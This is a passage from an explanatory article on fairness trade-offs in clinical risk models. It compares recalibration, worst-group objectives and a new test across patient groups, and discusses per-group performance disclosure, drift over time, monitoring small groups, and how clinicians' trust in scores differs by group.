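| Worst-group objective, without group as an input | 1,800 | 200 | −112.5 | +25 |
| New test | 225 | 100 | +84 | +38 |

Recalibration helps B as much as the worst-group objective would, without harming A. The new test is better for both groups but requires testing 2,000 people, so the team has to weigh its cost against about 97 additional true positives. If the hospital can't use group membership or afford the test, leaving the model unchanged is better overall than the worst-group objective, although B's patients would still miss referrals.

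The counts don't show which individuals benefit. Recalibration would refer 200 patients in B, about 140 of them unnecessarily. The team should check whether those 140 come mostly from one subgroup, such as younger patients, and ask clinicians to read a sample of the records. If the younger patients' risk is below 20%, the correction should apply only to the older ones.

*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* calls for developers to document trade-offs and justify them clinically. A useful record would give enough detail for others to disagree with the decision, which "the model is now fairer" does not. For example, the team could write that 200 more patients in group B will get a referral, about 60 of whom would otherwise have been missed, that nobody in group A will lose one, and that the hospital accepts 140 needless visits because a visit does little harm.

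### Publishing limits and monitoring

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends that researchers report the groups and settings in which a model predicts poorly. Roller and colleagues propose a leaflet like the one in a medicine package, with results for each group, a description of the training data, and warnings about groups that the data probably underrepresent. Doctors could use it to decide when to override the model, but a warning that predictions are "less accurate for Black women" would not be enough. They also need to know whether the model overstates or understates these patients' risk, and by how much near the threshold.

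Roller and colleagues also warn that transparency must not become a substitute for fairness. A hospital could publish a poor result, keep using the model and treat the problem as solved. They want each such result to lead to work on improving predictions for that group. For Black patients in their intensive-care data, halving the width of the interval would require data on roughly four times as many deaths, about 100 instead of 24. A team could publish that data-collection target with a date and the name of the person responsible.

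Groups that benefit least from a model at first may also be the first to lose out as it ages. The *Critical appraisal* review describes models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals. Researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and followed them for ten years. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, so the gap between the two groups grew.

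Monitoring small groups takes time. With 200 patients a year and an observed risk of 30%, one year's estimate has a margin of error of more than six percentage points, while five years of data reduce it to about three. Successful treatment also makes it harder to compare predicted risk with observed risk. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% all take a drug that prevents a quarter of events, only 7.5% will have an event. A team that recalibrated the model to 7.5% would then understate the risk of similar patients who aren't taking the drug.

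The team should also track how doctors use the scores. Gao and colleagues describe software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms but finds fewer cancers in women aged 40 to 49 than in older women. Doctors who trust it too much may miss cancers in the younger group. If it also gives that group more false alarms, doctors may ignore its warnings, including the correct ones. The model's measured error would be the same whether doctors trusted it too much or ignored it, so the team has to compare the model's output with what doctors did, separately for each group.
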